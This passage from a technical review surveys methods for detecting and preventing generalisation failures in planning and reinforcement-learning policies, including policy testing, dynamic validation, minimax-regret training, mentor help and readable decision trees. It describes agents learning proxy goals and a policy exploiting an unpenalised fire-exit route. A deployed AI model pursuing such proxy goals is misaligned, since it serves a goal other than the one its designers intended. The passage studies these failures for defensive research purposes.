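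A graph-network policy, trained with the penalty that Müller, Oster and colleagues introduced, solved nearly all instances of this special class. One likely reason is that the policy chooses one action at a time, so its training would have included states from the middle of plans, with instruments switched on, even if every training instance started with them off.

Stein and colleagues took the programs that achieved 100% coverage in their tests and verified by hand that each one works on every instance its domain's generator can produce. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test result, but it doesn't cover legal instances that the generator never produces. In Logistics, for example, standard instances set goals only for packages, although the domain also allows goals such as having a truck at a particular depot.

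Müller and colleagues tested two small language models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, at a low reasoning setting on Transport problems, in which vehicles deliver packages along roads. On ordinary instances, the share that each model solved quickly fell to nearly zero as size increased. The researchers then generated instances with only one package to deliver, a vehicle already beside it, and a destination one or two roads away. Each of these can be solved in three or four actions, however many irrelevant objects it contains.

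On this easier class, GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 75% at all sizes, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed below 50%. The larger model could usually find the relevant facts among 100 objects, so its failures on ordinary instances must come mostly from longer plans or from coordinating several deliveries. The smaller model often failed even when the plan was short. These results provide little evidence about stronger models or higher reasoning settings.

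To use this kind of test, someone first has to think of a class of instances that might cause trouble. Müller and colleagues suggest that a program could instead look for patterns in a planner's known failures and generate more instances like them.

### Searching for states where a policy fails

Policy testing looks for such failures directly. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, brought it to classical planning. They call a state *s* a bug in policy *π* if

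$$c_\pi(s)>h^*(s)$$

where *c*_π(*s*) is the cost of the policy's run from *s*, which is infinite if the run never reaches the goal, and *h*\*(*s*) is the cost of the cheapest plan. A bug is therefore a state from which the policy either fails although a plan exists or reaches the goal at needless cost. Failing in an unsolvable state is not a bug, because no policy could do better.

A testing program collects states by taking random walks through an instance and tries to show that each one is a bug, meaning that the policy could have done better from it. On large instances, finding the shortest plan takes too long, so the program has to use indirect evidence. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares the policy with versions saved earlier in training. Suppose the policy takes 40 steps to reach the goal from state *s* and passes through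 state *t* after the first ten. If an earlier version needs only 20 steps from *t*, then a 30-step plan from *s* exists, and both states are bugs.

Another test compares two states where every plan for the harder one also works for the easier one. A policy that solves only the harder state must have a bug. This test can't expose the parking policy, which solves the easy instances and fails on the hard ones. Comparing it with a conventional planner or an earlier version that delivers more packages could expose it.

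Sievers and colleagues tested ASNets policies on instances from the 2023 planning competition. The table shows, for each domain, how many test states the policy failed to solve and how many of these failures the combined tests proved to be bugs. The policy solved every test state in the other two domains, Ferry and Miconic.

| Domain | Failed states | Proved to be bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 65 | 100% |
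| Transport | 282 | 99.3% |
| Rovers | 1,956 | 99.2% |
| Blocksworld | 675 | 75.0% |
| Sokoban | 3,076 | 73.2% |
| Floortile | 2,569 | 9.6% |
| Spanner | 611 | 4.9% |
| Childsnack | 2,493 | 3.2% |

The figures in the last three rows may be low because the random walks led into dead ends, which these domains have, or because the tests missed plans that exist. AIProbe (2025), a testing tool for autonomous agents, distinguishes between such cases by solving each test task with a separate search-based planner, but this works only on tasks that the planner can handle.

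Taking unnecessary steps is weaker evidence of a problem than failing to reach the goal. In Spanner, the policy reached the goal from 4,895 test states, but nearly 80% of these states counted as bugs because a shorter plan existed. An agent that picks up every spanner it passes would have many such bugs, even though this habit helps it succeed on problems of every size.

More elaborate searches do not always find more bugs. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) re-examined a tool that repeatedly alters test inputs and uses a coverage measure to decide where to search. The tool found faults, but it performed better without the coverage measure.

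Policy testing can find lost capability, wrong rules and wrong goals, but it doesn't distinguish between them. It also checks a policy only against the stated goal and costs. If these don't forbid or penalize using the fire exit, testing won't count it as a bug when a delivery policy takes the shortest route through that exit.

### Choosing a policy with larger instances

The most direct way to prevent a wrong rule is to train on instances where it fails. Adding a few slightly longer paths to the training data greatly extended the range of Tong and colleagues' transformers, but training on mazes with loops made DT-Net less reliable on larger mazes. Larger instances may also be too hard for the planner that supplies the training examples. Testing a policy on them is easier, because a program only has to check whether the policy reaches the goal. Researchers can use larger instances as a validation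 set for choosing among versions of a policy saved during training.

The choice of which saved version of a policy to use can greatly affect how well it handles larger problems. In *ASNets*, training ended once the policy had solved every training instance in 20 consecutive rounds. *On Picking Good Policies* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) compared a similar rule with choosing the version that solved the most validation instances, which were generally larger than the training instances. With the second method, the average number of test instances solved rose from 6 to 81.8 out of 84 in Spanner and from 14.5 to 35.8 out of 60 in Childsnack. Both methods chose from versions saved during the same training runs, so a policy's success on small instances did not determine its success on larger ones.

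Including the results of policy testing in the choice raised coverage slightly in four of the ten domains but lowered it to 73.0 in Spanner. Using policy testing during training to decide which version to train further gave mixed results.

Once several versions of a policy solve every instance in a fixed validation set, the set can't show which of them is best. Gros and colleagues introduced dynamic validation to avoid this. After each round of training, the policy attempts ten new instances with one more object than the largest training instance, then ten with two more, and so on until it solves fewer than 30% of the instances at a given size. Its score is the sum of the fractions it solves at each size.

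Suppose the largest training instance has 15 objects. Version A solves every instance with 16 to 18 objects but only 20% of those with 19. Version B solves 90% at each size from 16 to 25 and 20% at 26. A fixed validation set of instances with 16 to 18 objects favours A. Dynamic validation adds up the fractions solved at each size, which gives A 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2 and B 10 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 9.2, so it favours B.

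The table shows the largest size each chosen policy reached before its coverage stayed below 30%. All three methods chose from the same training runs. The first picked the version whose predictions best matched an optimal planner on a fixed validation set, and the second picked the one that solved the most instances in that set.

| Domain | Largest training size | Fixed set, predictions | Fixed set, coverage | Dynamic validation |
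|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 14 | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 15 | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Childsnack | 15 | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Gripper | 15 | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Transport | 15 | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Satellite | 15 | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| Rovers | 17 | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Logistics | 15 | 13 | 15 | 29 |
| Visitall | 49 | 64 | 196 | 484 |

Dynamic validation gave the best result in all nine domains, and Gros and colleagues consider the advantage substantial in eight of them. It took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on a fixed set, but the extra time is needed only during training. The largest validation instances were often close in size to the largest test instances. The results therefore show how far a policy can scale beyond its training examples, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform on instances larger than those used to select it.

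Dynamic validation reduces lost capability, and it can also reject a wrong rule or goal that causes failures on the validation instances. But it can only select from what training has produced. It also depends on an instance generator, so it could have rejected the faulty Satellite program only if some generated instances had started with an instrument switched on.

### Training where regret is greatest

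Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed the training to prevent an agent from learning a wrong goal, or proxy goal. They call the danger a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, in which distinguishing levels make up a small share *α* of the levels in training but a larger share in later use. In a distinguishing level, an agent that pursues the proxy goal can miss much of the intended reward.

They proved that, with total reward scaled from 0 to 1, ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy goal if *α* is no larger than *ε*. Here, *ε* is how far the policy's average reward may be below the best possible when training stops.

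Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a level *θ* and the reward the policy earns there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

*V* is the expected total reward. If lower plan costs mean higher rewards, the bugs in policy testing are states with positive regret.

Suppose the reward in Delivery is the share of packages delivered. The parking policy has zero regret with up to three packages, but with ten it gets a reward of 0.3, a regret of 0.7. If one in 1,000 training instances has ten packages and the rest have at most three, parking lowers the average reward by only 0.0007, so ordinary training may never correct it.

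Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose maximum regret across levels is as small as possible. If the agent can see which level it is in, one policy could be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within *ε* of this minimum then has regret of at most *ε* in every level, however rare that level was in training. This rules out the parking policy if *ε* is below 0.7 and the available levels include one with ten packages.

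In practice, the training program repeatedly tries the agent on new random levels, keeps those where the agent's estimated regret is high, and trains the agent on levels from this collection. A more advanced version also makes small changes to the collected levels. The method requires extra computation, including running the agent on new levels just to estimate its regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods on 15×15 grids. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the random levels. With ordinary training, agents in a corner maze and in keys and chests pursued the proxy goal unless this share was at least about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough for them to learn the intended goal. All the regret-based methods learned the intended goal in the corner maze when the share was 1%. The version that changes levels did so in all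 three environments even at 0.001%, or one level in 100,000, when given the exact regret.

Calculating the exact regret requires a separate algorithm that finds the best possible reward in every level. Without one, the researchers used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. With this estimate, the advanced version did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Distinguishing levels there had ten keys but only three chests, and the agent rarely earned a high reward in them by chance. The highest recorded reward was therefore low, so the regret was underestimated.

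The method mainly targets wrong goals, but it can also correct lost capability, because that causes regret too. It needs levels that reveal the problem and a reward that is correct in those levels, so it can't use instances that are too large for anyone to judge. When no random level was distinguishing, the advanced version could still prevent a wrong goal, but only if its changes could create distinguishing levels, as adding a package would in Delivery. The experiments kept the grid size fixed, so they don't show how well the method handles larger maps.

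Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea with policy testing in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*. They regularly searched for bugs during reinforcement learning and started some training runs from the states where they found them. Across six games and driving simulations, this clearly reduced the number of bugs in two, slightly reduced it in two and gave mixed results in two. High-scoring policies became somewhat less common. The researchers warn that when there are few bugs, an agent may overfit to the states where they were found.

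### Asking a mentor

If designers can't include every new situation in training, an agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Their agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right end. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

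The researchers first made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. They set the uncertainty threshold for asking based on the agent's uncertainty in training, which let them control how often it asked. Even rare help increased the number of coins collected. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried a program that looks for anomalies in either the screen image or the agent's internal activity. This worked better, especially with the internal activity, but no better than asking for help at random moments. Random requests also clearly outperformed requests based on the agent's uncertainty. The researchers suspect that random requests bring help earlier, before the agent has passed the coin.

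To see how much better the timing of requests for help could be, the researchers trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The network that was given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other network, which was given only the agent's internal activity, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, usually near ledges. They concluded that the agent's internal activity does not represent the coin. If so, seeing the coin in an unusual place can't make the agent unsure.

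This may not be true of every agent with a wrong goal. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied did keep track of the cheese, so a program monitoring its internal activity might detect when the cheese was in an unusual place.

Asking for help can reduce the harm from both wrong goals and lost capability, but not when the agent is confidently wrong. A planner could count the objects and ask for help whenever an instance is larger than those in training, but it would then ask even on instances it can solve. Help also takes the mentor's time. Trinh and colleagues measured how often the agent asked but did not include a penalty for each request. On a very large instance, there may be no mentor who knows the right action.

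### Simulating a change in size

Buffelli, Liò and Vandin (2022), in *SizeShiftReg*, tried to make graph networks less sensitive to size by using only small graphs. Their program makes a smaller copy of each training graph by merging groups of nodes. It then penalizes the network if the numbers it computes for the nodes have a different distribution in the copy than in the original. The training loss is

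$$\mathcal L+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{size}}$$

where the first term measures errors on the task, the second measures the difference between the distributions, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Networks were trained to classify molecules and other graphs on the smallest half of each collection, then tested on the largest tenth. The test graphs were on average three to nine times larger than the training graphs. The penalty improved average performance by up to 30% but made each round of training about 50% longer.

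Buffelli and colleagues assume that whatever determines the right answer doesn't depend on the graph's size. This may hold for some properties of a molecule, but plans often depend on counts and distances. Merging two packages into one would reduce the number of deliveries, and merging neighbouring cells would shorten the routes. A network that treated a graph and its merged version alike could lose information it needs. The method therefore mainly helps with lost capability in classification. It would not correct a wrong rule or goal that gives the same answer for a graph and its smaller copy.

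The penalty that Müller, Oster and colleagues later used for planning makes the network give worse scores to actions that the optimal planner did not choose, instead of simulating a change in size. On seven sets of competition problems, it raised average coverage to 57.9%, compared with 27.0% for a network that evaluates every possible next state. A version that also used a quick lower limit on the cost of each alternative action reached 59.7%. However, if the planner's examples also fit a wrong rule, the penalty reinforces that rule.

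### Policies that people can read

If people can read a policy, they may find a wrong rule before it causes a failure. One readable policy is a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single input. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning. In a small grid world with a goal and lava, the tree showed that the agent had learned a wrong goal. The researcher could see from the tree which change to test, and moving the goal and the lava confirmed the problem.

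This approach can reveal both wrong rules and wrong goals, but it restricts the kinds of policy that designers can use. A tree over individual pixels would be hard to understand, and a tree with a fixed list of inputs cannot accept extra objects. Rules over features such as "the number of packages remaining" can handle extra objects, but a policy with 50 such rules, like the one for Sokoban, is still hard to check by reading.

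People can also overlook mistakes in code they can read. The faulty Satellite program was ordinary Python, and the faulty Driverlog policy consisted of explicit rules. A machine-checked proof of correctness would have exposed either mistake, provided its constraints did not exclude the instances where the policy failed.
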